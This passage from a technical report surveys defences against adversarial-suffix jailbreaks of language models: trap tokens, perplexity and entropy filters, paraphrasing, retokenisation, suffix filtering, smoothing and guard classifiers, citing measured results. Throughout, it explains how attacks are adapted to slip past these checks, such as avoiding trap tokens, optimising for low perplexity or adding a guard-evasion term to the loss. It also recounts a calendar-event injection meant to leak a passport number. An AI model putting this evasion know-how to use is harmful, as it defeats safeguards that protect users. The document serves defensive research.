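and flags the prompt if Φ exceeds a threshold. Du and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at ordinary text, and it came out at zero, so a single trap token is enough. The tracing step is in effect a keyword filter with 100 entries. It can work because the defender has trained the model to draw searches towards those entries.

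Du and colleagues tested Snare with five suffix attacks on three open models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination. Without a defence, 53% of attempts succeeded. With Snare, the share that succeeded without being traced fell to 1%.

Most of that fall came from attacks failing outright. Only 124 of the 1,500 attempts (8.27%) got a harmful answer from the modified models. Tracing caught 109 of those 124, the reported 87.90%, and missed the other 15.

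The 87.90% depends heavily on one attack, which was designed to produce suffixes that transfer between models. It accounted for 91 of the 124 successes, and Snare traced all 91. For the other four attacks combined, Snare traced 18 of 33 successes (55%), including four of nine for GCG.

An attacker who knows the trap tokens can also ban them from the search, just as the toy spammer avoided words on the blocklist. Du and colleagues tried this with GCG on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of optimised prompts containing a trap token fell from 20% to 1%, so checking prompts against the list would miss nearly all of them. Yet none of the attacks succeeded, even with eight times the usual number of search steps, whereas GCG had succeeded on 28% of requests before the model was modified. The protection in this test therefore came from the change to the model.

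Snare's false positive rate varies between models. On ordinary text from three question-answering and common-sense reasoning datasets, tracing wrongly flagged an average of 0.23% of inputs for two of the models. The average was 4.95% for the third, Vicuna 13B, where the filter had to match character strings instead of tokens. Program code might produce more false positives, since a word like "String" is common there and often has no space in front of it.

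The modification also lowered Vicuna's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 54.6% to 50.4%, while the other two models lost less than two points. Only someone with access to a model's parameters can install Snare. Tracing works only for attacks that search for a free-form suffix, because a fluent jailbreak written by a person would contain a trap token only by chance.

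## Can a filter catch improbable text instead of forbidden words?

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how improbable a piece of text is. A perplexity filter blocks prompts that are too improbable, so nobody has to list forbidden strings in advance. Such filters work well against GCG suffixes that weren't optimised to evade them. But they also flag many unusual, harmless prompts, and an attacker can search for suffixes that are less improbable.

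### Measuring how strange a text is

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "thank you very", for example, it should give "much" a high probability and "trombone" a very low one. Perplexity summarises how improbable the tokens of a text were on average:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign, and exponentiates the result.

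Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50. Their product is 1/1,000, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, which is 10. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 10 equally likely options.

The result depends on which model computes the perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model released in 2019. Jain and colleagues had each chat model compute the perplexity of its own prompts, which adds little computation because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

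Text can have a low perplexity without making sense. Alon and Kamfonas started their GCG runs from a suffix of one punctuation mark repeated 20 times. Some prompts still had this suffix when the search ended, and their perplexity was below 18 because repetition is easy to predict.

### Why filters use windows

In a suffix attack, the strange text follows an ordinary request, and averaging over the whole prompt can hide it. Suppose a prompt has 40 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

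$$\exp\left(\frac{40\ln 20+20\ln 5000}{60}\right)\approx 126$$

A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would let this prompt through. The attacker could also lower the perplexity of the whole prompt to about 33 by including 200 ordinary tokens instead of 40.

A windowed filter splits the prompt into short windows, computes the perplexity of each, and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. In this example, at least one ten-token window falls entirely within the suffix, and its perplexity is 5,000 however much ordinary text surrounds it.

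A short suffix may not fill a window. If a window contains five ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and five suffix tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, its overall perplexity is √(20 × 5,000), or about 316. The defender could use shorter windows, but then a single rare word or typing error in a harmless prompt would affect the result more.

### Results against ordinary GCG

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of perplexity filter on five chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They set the thresholds using AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language. The whole-prompt filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any request, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests.

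All the plain harmful requests therefore passed both filters, as intended. The filters were meant to catch suffixes, leaving plain requests to the model's refusal training.

The windowed filter caught every prompt with a GCG suffix. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of these attacks on one model and none on the other four. Without a filter, the same attacks succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

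Alon and Kamfonas found a similarly clear signal in 1,407 prompts they generated with GCG. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except those that still had the starting suffix.

### The cost of false alarms

A filter also has to let harmless prompts through. Jain and colleagues tested their filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for chatbots. On average, the whole-prompt filter wrongly blocked 6.29% of these and the windowed filter wrongly blocked 8.87%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from about 2% on ChatGLM to 16% on Guanaco.

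A false positive rate of 8.87% is a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. The filter would flag

$$999{,}900\times 0.0887\approx 88{,}700$$

harmless prompts. Even if it also caught all 100 attacks, only about one in 890 flagged prompts would be an attack. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

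The figure of 100 attacks is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 4.2% of prompts were attacks, about a third of the flagged prompts would be genuine. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) used that share in one test to match the proportion of toxic and unsafe inputs in real chat logs. But most toxic inputs don't contain an optimised suffix, so the share of suffix attacks is probably much lower.

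Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one in ten harmless prompts. They suggested using the filter to decide which prompts should go through further defences, or to help identify malicious users.

Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were common for single words and short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or languages other than English. A filter that blocks improbable text will therefore raise more false alarms for programmers and people who don't write in English than for most users.

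Alon and Kamfonas noticed that many of the most improbable harmless prompts were very short, whereas a suffix attack must be fairly long to hold both a request and a suffix. They trained a small classifier on the perplexity and length of prompts. High perplexity counts as less suspicious in a prompt of three tokens than in one of fifty.

This classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Its published scores imply only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, far fewer than a plain threshold would produce. But the harmless prompts came from the same seven sources as the training data, so the false alarm rate might be higher on a real service. The classifier also missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which had about the same perplexity as ordinary text.

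### When the attacker optimises for low perplexity

None of those GCG attacks took the filter into account. An attacker who knows about it can change the loss so that the search also favours probable text. Jain and colleagues tested this with a weighted sum:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

The first term is GCG's usual loss, and the second is low when the suffix has a low perplexity. The weight α sets how much each term counts in the search.

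GCG struggled to achieve both goals. With the largest weight at which the attack was still usable, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The suffixes were also much less effective, doing little better than the harmful request on its own.

Shorter suffixes did better. Jain and colleagues compared three lengths with the same weight and a ten-token window:

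| Length of suffix | Attack success rate without the filter | Share that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

A suffix is useful to an attacker only if it passes the filter and gets a harmful answer. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 17% of the 10-token suffixes would do both, compared with about 5% of the 20-token ones.

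Jain and colleagues found these results surprisingly good for the defender. In image recognition, attackers could usually defeat a detector by adding it to the loss. A suffix has only a few tokens to change, which leaves less room to evade the detector as well. The researchers said that better search methods might or might not remove this advantage.

### A common limit for comparing attacks

A stronger test two years later gave a less encouraging result. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare attacks under the same rules. Their threat model, which defines what an attacker is allowed to do, counts a jailbreak only if its text stays below a fixed perplexity limit.

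They computed perplexity without a neural network, by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens, known as bigrams, in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of one token after another is simply

$$P(\text{second}\mid\text{first})=\frac{\text{number of times the pair appears}}{\text{number of times the first token appears}}$$

For example, if "peanut" appears 1,000 times and "butter" follows it 400 times, the probability of "butter" after "peanut" is 0.4. The researchers added one to the count of every pair so that a pair missing from the data wouldn't have a probability of zero.

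The filter only looks up counts of token pairs in a table, so it is fast and gives a prompt the same score whichever chatbot it protects. A person can also see which pairs made the prompt look strange. Longer sequences worked less well than pairs because many natural sequences of three or more tokens never appear in the data.

The filter checks every window of eight tokens (seven adjacent pairs) and rejects a prompt if any window has a perplexity of 38,276 or more. Boreiko and colleagues chose this limit so that 99.9% of natural text would pass, and about the same share of prompts passed in a separate set of instructions.

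The limit is very lenient. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of one in 50 and a strange pair one in a million. A window with four strange pairs and three ordinary ones has a perplexity of about 14,000, which passes. With five strange pairs out of seven, the perplexity rises to about 59,000 and the filter blocks the prompt.

Even so, the filter stopped almost all ordinary GCG attacks. It did the same to a random-search attack, which needs no gradient and was the most successful attack in the study. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted both attacks by making the searches consider only changes that stayed within the limit. They also adapted three attacks designed to produce fluent text, and tried all five on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The average success rates were:

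| Attack | No filter, original attack | With filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| Most successful fluent attack | 22% | 19% |
| Other two fluent attacks | 13% and 10% | 13% and 10% |

The attacks remained almost as successful after being adapted to the filter. Attacks that usually produce gibberish do not necessarily need it to work. The adapted versions of GCG and random search did better on average than the attacks designed for fluency when all of them had to meet the same limit on improbable text.

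The random search got through by using more common pairs of tokens in the adapted attacks. On Llama 2 7B, the original attack relied heavily on pairs that never appeared in the trillion tokens of text. The adapted attack rarely used such pairs and chose common ones much more often. Evidently, enough suffixes made of more ordinary pairs worked for the search to find some.

Boreiko and colleagues wrote that the low success rates in the 2023 tests had created "a false sense of security". One likely reason for the difference is how each team built the filter into its search. The weighted sum keeps favouring more probable text, even after the text would already pass the filter. A fixed limit requires only that the text be probable enough to pass, so the search can otherwise optimise for a harmful answer.

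The new filter flagged only about 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with nearly 9% for Jain and colleagues' windowed filter. Boreiko and colleagues also tried stricter limits against the random search on Llama 2 7B, using 50 requests. When the limit let through only 95% of natural text, the attack struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time. But at that limit, a service that receives a million harmless prompts would block about 50,000 of them, compared with about 1,000 at the original limit.

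The limit also worked badly for some languages. The researchers translated the harmful requests into 12 languages, without adding any attack, to see how often the filter would reject ordinary wording. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals but 29% of the German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. It rejected none of the Chinese or Korean translations. The text used for counting was officially all in English, so a service with users in many countries would need to count pairs in their languages too.

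Boreiko and colleagues tested whether a filter based on a language model, which takes much more context into account, is harder to evade than one based on a table of pairs. They replaced their filter with the kinds that Jain's and Alon's teams had used, each set to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts. The random search succeeded on 62% of requests against every filter, compared with 90% without a filter.

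The table of pairs increased the attacks' computation by about half, whereas the windowed filter based on Llama 2 multiplied it by nearly seven. Jain and colleagues would count that increase as protection, while Boreiko and colleagues call it security by obscurity.

### Fluent attacks and longer patterns

Other researchers optimise suffixes for both fluency and a harmful answer from the start, either by choosing tokens that serve both goals or by training a second model to write the suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 suffix attacks from five families, including GCG and several of these methods. They selected the same number of harmless prompts, with perplexities matching those of the more fluent attacks.

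The researchers scored each filter by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models tested. It was bound to do badly because the researchers had chosen harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the attacks. The result shows how the filter performs when attacks fall within the normal range, but not how often that happens in real traffic.

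Windowed perplexity did much better, scoring between 0.77 and 0.91. Even attacks that look ordinary on average often contain a few improbable stretches. But the best window length ranged from 1 to 15 tokens depending on the model, so an operator would have to tune it.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed a filter that needs no window. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

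$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one token and about 4.6 if it splits the probability equally among 100 tokens. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on the probability of the actual next token.

The filter first measures the typical entropy in the developer's own fixed instructions, which come before the user's message. It then expresses the entropy at each token of the message as a number Z, which is positive if the model is more uncertain than usual and negative if it is less so. Finally, it keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

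$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t)$$

Suppose the filter raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. In a harmless message with Z values of 0.5, −1, 3, −2 and −1.5, the total goes from 0.5 to 0, up to 3, then down to 1 and back to 0, so the one surprising word doesn't trigger the alarm. In a suffix where Z stays at 0.8, no single token stands out, but the total reaches 5.6 after seven tokens and triggers the alarm.

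On Llama 2 7B, this method scored 0.88, compared with 0.77 for Alshaalan and Rodrigues's baseline, a windowed filter. Its advantage was smaller on most of the other models, and it did slightly worse than the windowed filter on Vicuna 7B.

Most of the improvement came from the running total. Keeping it but replacing entropy with the improbability of each actual token raised the score on Llama 2 7B to 0.92. The token probabilities used to calculate perplexity are therefore still useful against fairly fluent attacks, but a plain average loses some of the information in them.

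The running total did no better than windowed perplexity on new attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this by choosing the alarm threshold without using one family of attacks, then running the filter on that family. At the threshold that gave the best overall results on Llama 2 7B, about 20% of the filter's alarms were still on harmless prompts, compared with 34% to 45% for the windowed filters. Half of the prompts in that test were attacks, so the proportion of alarms that are false would be far higher on a service where attacks are rare.

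### What a perplexity filter is still good for

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested a whole-prompt perplexity filter against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B. The filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks, which included handwritten jailbreaks, requests in Bengali and conversations that became harmful over several turns. It reduced GCG's success rate only from 13% to 10%.

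It is odd that so many GCG prompts passed Wang and colleagues' filter, given that Jain and colleagues' filters had caught nearly all of them. The threshold may explain part of the difference. Both teams set it at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of harmful requests, but they used different collections. Because a maximum depends on a single prompt, one unusual request can make the filter much more lenient.

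The perplexity filter had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 set-ups that Wang and colleagues compared, and it added almost no delay. They measured the rate on harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. Such prompts can trigger a keyword filter, but a perplexity filter measures how improbable the wording is, regardless of topic. It might do worse on harmless code or mathematics.

A perplexity detector can fail completely on fluent jailbreaks that work through their meaning. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one flagged none of 3,000 records.

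Because the check takes little compute, an operator could run it on every prompt and use the result to decide when to run a slower defence. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with their running-total filter and Llama Guard. They sent a prompt to Llama Guard only if the filter's score was high enough, and otherwise treated it as harmless. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, this avoided up to 42% of the calls to one version of Llama Guard without making detection worse overall. The best windowed perplexity filter avoided 18%.

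However, all the attacks in that stream had optimised suffixes. A fluent jailbreak written by a person might get a low perplexity score and never reach the guard model, even if the guard model would have recognised it. An operator worried about such jailbreaks would do better to run the guard model on every prompt and use the perplexity score as extra evidence.

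## Does rewriting the input remove the perturbation?

A defender can rewrite every prompt before it reaches the model, without first deciding which prompts are attacks. GCG tests each suffix token alongside the exact tokens around it, so a small change may ruin the combination, whereas a plain request keeps its meaning when reworded. Rewriting usually weakens suffixes that an attacker optimised without the rewriting step. But it also worsens answers to harmless prompts, and some attacks survive it.

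Suppose a rewriting step keeps each token with a probability of 90%. The chance that all 20 tokens of a suffix survive is then

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

The attack might succeed more often than that, because a suffix can still work with a few tokens changed.

Even perfect rewriting removes only the suffix. The harmful request is still there, and the model has to refuse it.

### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. In most cases, ChatGPT reworded the request and left out the suffix. The attack success rates were:

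| Model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain request, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing cancelled nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little on Alpaca because that model answers almost any harmful request, with or without a suffix. The small improvement there came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase harmful requests. An attacker may therefore have to get past the paraphraser's refusal training as well as the target's.

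Paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered answer quality by about 10% to 15%, depending on the model. One reason is that ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, so Vicuna received the answer as its prompt and generated a reply thanking the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, so the loss could be greater for long prompts.

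The loss in answer quality is smaller if the defender paraphrases only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags. If the filter wrongly flags 9% of harmless prompts, and paraphrasing them lowers answer quality by 10%, the average loss across all harmless prompts is about 0.9%. A user whose prompt is wrongly flagged gets a slightly worse answer instead of having the prompt blocked.

### Attacks on the paraphraser

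The paraphraser is itself a language model, so an attacker can use optimisation to search for text that it will turn into a working suffix. Jain and colleagues tried this with full access to a paraphraser based on Llama 2 7B, and found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of a target string.

That is a single demonstration, and it required access to the paraphraser's parameters. Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be harder if the defender kept the paraphraser and its instructions secret, but didn't test this. With full access, the attack is practical. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past eight defences, including paraphrasing, more than half the time.

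Secrecy may also matter less for attacks that don't depend on exact wording. According to *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), paraphrasing users' queries gave document-retrieval systems little protection, and attacks that anticipated the paraphrasing were as effective as before.

### When a defence only stalls the search

A defence can make an attack fail in testing without making the model safer. Suppose a preprocessing step rounds each input to the nearest whole number before a classifier sees it. Inputs of 2.3 and 2.4 both become 2, so a small change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and a gradient search has no direction to follow. But 2.6 becomes 3, and if the classifier gets 3 wrong, an attacker could still find that error by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation.

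Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this problem "obfuscated gradients", and it is also known as gradient obfuscation. They described three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because a step such as rounding has no useful gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices each time it runs.
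- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use, because the computation has too many steps.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported that seven of nine image defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Researchers later began using five common signs of obfuscated gradients as a checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that these signs don't cover every case. A defence can pass the checklist and still appear robust only because the attacker's gradient search stalled.

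Paraphrasing could cause the first two forms. It replaces one string of discrete tokens with another, so no gradient passes through it in the usual way, and its output may be worded differently each time.

Google DeepMind saw something similar in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In one test, an attacker planted text in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.0 reveal a user's passport number. A second model paraphrased the event before Gemini read it. The researchers first tried attacks optimised without the paraphraser, then repeated the optimisation with the paraphraser in place:

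| Attack | No defence | Paraphrasing, original attack | Paraphrasing, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction plus random tokens | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| Fluent text, revised by a critic model | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Fluent text, found by a tree search | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

Two of the attacks did worse after the attacker adapted them to the defence. Knowing about a defence shouldn't hurt an attacker, who can always reuse the old text. The researchers suspected an effect like gradient obfuscation, in which the paraphraser makes the search's feedback too noisy to follow. None of these searches used gradients, but they did rely on feedback about whether each change had helped.

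The higher of the two results for each attack is therefore the better guide to the risk. On that basis, paraphrasing stopped most of the random-token attacks but almost none of the best fluent ones. A planted instruction in ordinary English still means the same thing after paraphrasing.

Stalling an attacker's search may still help the defender. Jain and colleagues mention a preprocessing defence for images, published in 2022, that nobody had broken when they wrote, although later analysis suggested that an attack was possible but needed too much computation. That protection could disappear if somebody finds a better search method.

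### Breaking tokens into smaller pieces

A gentler method keeps the text but changes how the tokeniser splits it. Many tokenisers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge pairs that often occur together. If the tokeniser skips some merges at random, "studying" might become "study" and "ing" instead of one token. The model can usually still process the word correctly, but it no longer receives an optimised suffix as the tokens the search found.

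Jain and colleagues tried skipping different shares of the merges and got the best results on Vicuna and Guanaco at 40%. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but it didn't fall on a third model, Falcon. Paraphrasing gave Vicuna much stronger protection.

Breaking up tokens also worsened answers to harmless instructions. In comparisons, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%. The same text takes up more tokens once they are broken up, and a model can process only a limited number at once.

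Worse, the method made the models answer more harmful requests even when there was no suffix. The share Vicuna answered rose from 6% under normal tokenisation to 11% with broken tokens, and Guanaco's rose from 31% to 33%. The models had learned to refuse requests split into tokens in the normal way, and that training carried over imperfectly to other splits. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) reports that models comply with harmful requests more often as the splits move further from the normal ones.

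Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) investigated why in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activations of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The probe recognised every harmful test prompt under normal tokenisation, but only 32% when the researchers searched for token splits that would weaken refusals. A second probe, which identified the topic of a request, still did better than chance. The model evidently kept some information about the topic but lost much of the signal that leads it to refuse.

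Jain and colleagues speculated in 2023 that training on broken tokens might solve this problem. Wolf and colleagues trained the model to respond to each broken-up prompt as it had responded to the normal version. The success rate of the token-splitting attack fell from 40% to between 2% and 4%, and the best versions of the model refused hardly any more safe prompts than before. The training had to include harmful requests, because with harmless prompts alone the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time.

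The same training also reduced unsafe answers to requests with spelling errors. Eight random character changes raised the original model's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%, but the trained versions stayed at or below 1%. A defender who alters the input therefore has to check that the model still refuses harmful requests after they are altered.

Two versions of the training made OLMo and another model more vulnerable to one suffix attack. A third version, which matched the model's activations at the end of the prompt, reduced that attack's success on all three models tested, but it also lowered general benchmark scores the most on the two smaller models.

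### Cutting out the suffix

A defender could remove the suffix and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A segmentation model splits the prompt into pieces of roughly sentence length. It doesn't depend on punctuation, which a suffix may lack or misuse.
2. A small classifier based on BERT, an older language model, labels each piece as normal or part of a suffix.
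3. A few fixed rules correct likely mistakes. For example, a single flagged piece between two normal ones counts as normal.
4. The system deletes the flagged pieces and passes the rest to the chatbot.

Khachaturov and Mullins reasoned that if one model can learn to write working suffixes, the suffixes must share a pattern that another model could learn to recognise. They trained their classifier on harmless instructions joined to suffixes drawn from a collection of 419,429.

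An attack counted as successful if any of 20 suffixes worked on a request. By that measure, the filter reduced success on Llama 2 7B from 81.1% to 1.8% with one suffix generator and from 93.1% to 4.0% with a newer one. Success fell from 18.4% to 3.9% on GPT-4 and from 92.1% to 16.9% on GPT-3.5, which remained more vulnerable.

The filter removed the suffix completely in 76.4% of cases. In one failure on GPT-3.5, it left behind two ordinary-looking words, which were enough for the jailbreak to work. In 2.9% of cases it deleted the whole prompt.

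The two models in the filter need only about 1.7 GB of graphics memory, and the chatbot runs just once per prompt. Scores changed by no more than 1.5% on most benchmarks, but fell further on two tests of common-sense reasoning, with a loss of 5.1% for Llama 3.1 8B on one of them.

The test suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training data, so the results mainly measure how well the filter recognises familiar kinds of attack. Khachaturov and Mullins also tried two techniques designed to evade perplexity filters. On GPT-3.5, these succeeded on 80% and 78% of requests without the filter, and on 18% and 16% with it. But neither was designed to evade this filter, and the researchers didn't test suffixes optimised to make its classifier label them as normal, which is what an attacker with access to the classifier would try.

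### Voting over several rewrites

A single rewrite may happen to leave an attack working. A smoothing defence makes several altered copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each, and follows the majority. If each copy has a probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the copies are independent, the chance that at least three out of five do so is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For p = 0.2, this is about 6%, so the vote helps. For p = 0.6, it is about 68%, so the vote makes things slightly worse. Voting makes whichever result is already more common even more likely.

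Some smoothing defences, such as SmoothLLM, change random characters. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tried to preserve the prompt's meaning instead. Their system can rewrite a prompt in seven ways, including correcting spelling, summarising, paraphrasing and translating into French. A small trained network chooses which to use for each prompt. The chatbot answers ten rewritten copies, a judge model labels each answer as a refusal or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority.

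With the defence in place, GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 2% on Vicuna 13B and from 92% to 0% on Llama 2 7B. However, the GCG suffixes had been optimised against the undefended models, and the network that chose the rewrites had trained on other GCG attacks. Ji and colleagues did not run a GCG attack adapted to the defence, but they did adapt two attacks that produce readable prompts. These succeeded on 34% and 42% of requests on Vicuna, compared with 76% and 90% without the defence.

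The effect on ordinary prompts depended on the model. Accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 46.8% to 44.2% on Vicuna, but from 44.7% to 31.1% on Llama 2. Using ten copies also requires ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgements, or about 30 model calls instead of one.

Ji and colleagues also found that only 17 of 100 GCG prompts lost the suffix altogether when Vicuna paraphrased them. In the other 83, it turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as a request to write the answer as a poem or as computer code. People were then shown an answer to one of two GCG prompts, along with paraphrases of both. They picked the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes therefore carry a meaning that the model can use and a paraphrase can preserve. That meaning is rarely enough for a jailbreak, since GCG succeeded on 12% of requests when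 Ji and colleagues used only paraphrases in their voting system.

Rewriting the input weakens fluent jailbreaks much less. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested semantic smoothing against them, with seven copies, on six newer open models. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without the defence and 16.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Four of the models refused every prompt without the defence and nearly every prompt with it. The other two complied more often with the defence, rising from 24% to 32% and from 56% to 62.5%.

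## Can a trained classifier do what a list cannot?

A guard model is a trained classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It can recognise a harmful request even when the wording is not on any list, and skilled attackers have needed tens of hours to break the strongest guard systems. But a guard model is also a neural network, so an attacker who has its parameters can compute its gradient and search for an input that gets past both the guard and the chatbot.

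### Learning from labelled examples

A developer builds a guard model by labelling texts safe or unsafe and training a network to predict the labels. The network usually starts out as a language model, so it already represents different wordings of a request similarly. A guard trained on one request for a poison can therefore often catch a paraphrase or translation that a blocklist would miss. The guard gives each text a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking.

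A guard can read the prompt, the answer, or the activations inside the chatbot. Reading the answer is especially useful against adversarial suffixes because the suffix is in the prompt, while a harmful answer has to contain the harmful information, usually in readable form. A guard that reads activations is called a probe. It can be very small because the chatbot has already done most of the computation.

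Some guard models learn something close to a keyword list. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guard models often rely too much on particular keywords. If nearly every training text containing "bomb" is unsafe, for example, a guard can score well by learning that one word. It may then flag a history question that contains the word and miss a dangerous request that avoids it. Tasawong and colleagues also found that discouraging these shortcuts was not enough, and that training had to promote the features that matter as well.

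### The guard has a gradient too

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the chatbot likely to begin its answer by agreeing. An attacker who also has the guard's parameters can add a second term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}-\lambda\log p_{\text{guard}}(\text{safe}\mid\text{request}+\text{suffix})$$

The new term is low when the guard rates the prompt as likely to be safe, and λ sets its weight. The term is 4.6λ if the guard gives the prompt a 1% chance of being safe, and about 0.1λ at 90%. The gradient of the whole loss favours tokens that lower both the original loss and the new term.

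The method of attack is the same as for a perplexity filter. But perplexity measures one fixed property of a text, while a guard classifier's output depends on everything it learned in training, including any shortcuts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) examined how GCG suffixes fool four BERT-family safety classifiers. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see whether the verdict changes.

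The same two stages appeared in all four classifiers. The misleading signal forms at the suffix tokens in early MLP layers, which process each token separately. Attention then carries the signal to the other tokens, including those of the request.

Independent GCG runs activated the same small set of neurons in those early layers. The researchers worked out what the neurons respond to and used this to write readable adversarial texts, which also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times larger. An attacker who knows a guard's weak features may therefore be able to exploit them without running a search.

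### Filters against attacks that ignore them

Xin and colleagues tested six filters against ten published jailbreaks, using seven chat models and 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. None of the jailbreaks was adapted to a filter. The set did not include GCG, but it included AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write readable suffixes.

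They also measured how well each filter sorted plain prompts, without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

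The first four are trained classifiers. o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, judged each text without special training. GradSafe uses gradients for defence. It pairs a prompt with an agreeing answer, computes the chatbot's gradient, and compares it with the pattern that harmful prompts usually produce.

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt, so its near-perfect detection of jailbreaks doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The other filters' false positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because each harmless prompt shares its topic with a harmful one. For instance, one filter flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

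The jailbreaks were harder to detect than the plain prompts, but most still failed to get through. The following results are for Llama Guard protecting Mistral 7B, an open model that almost always gave in to some of these attacks:

| Attack | Success without a filter | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the answer | Missed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
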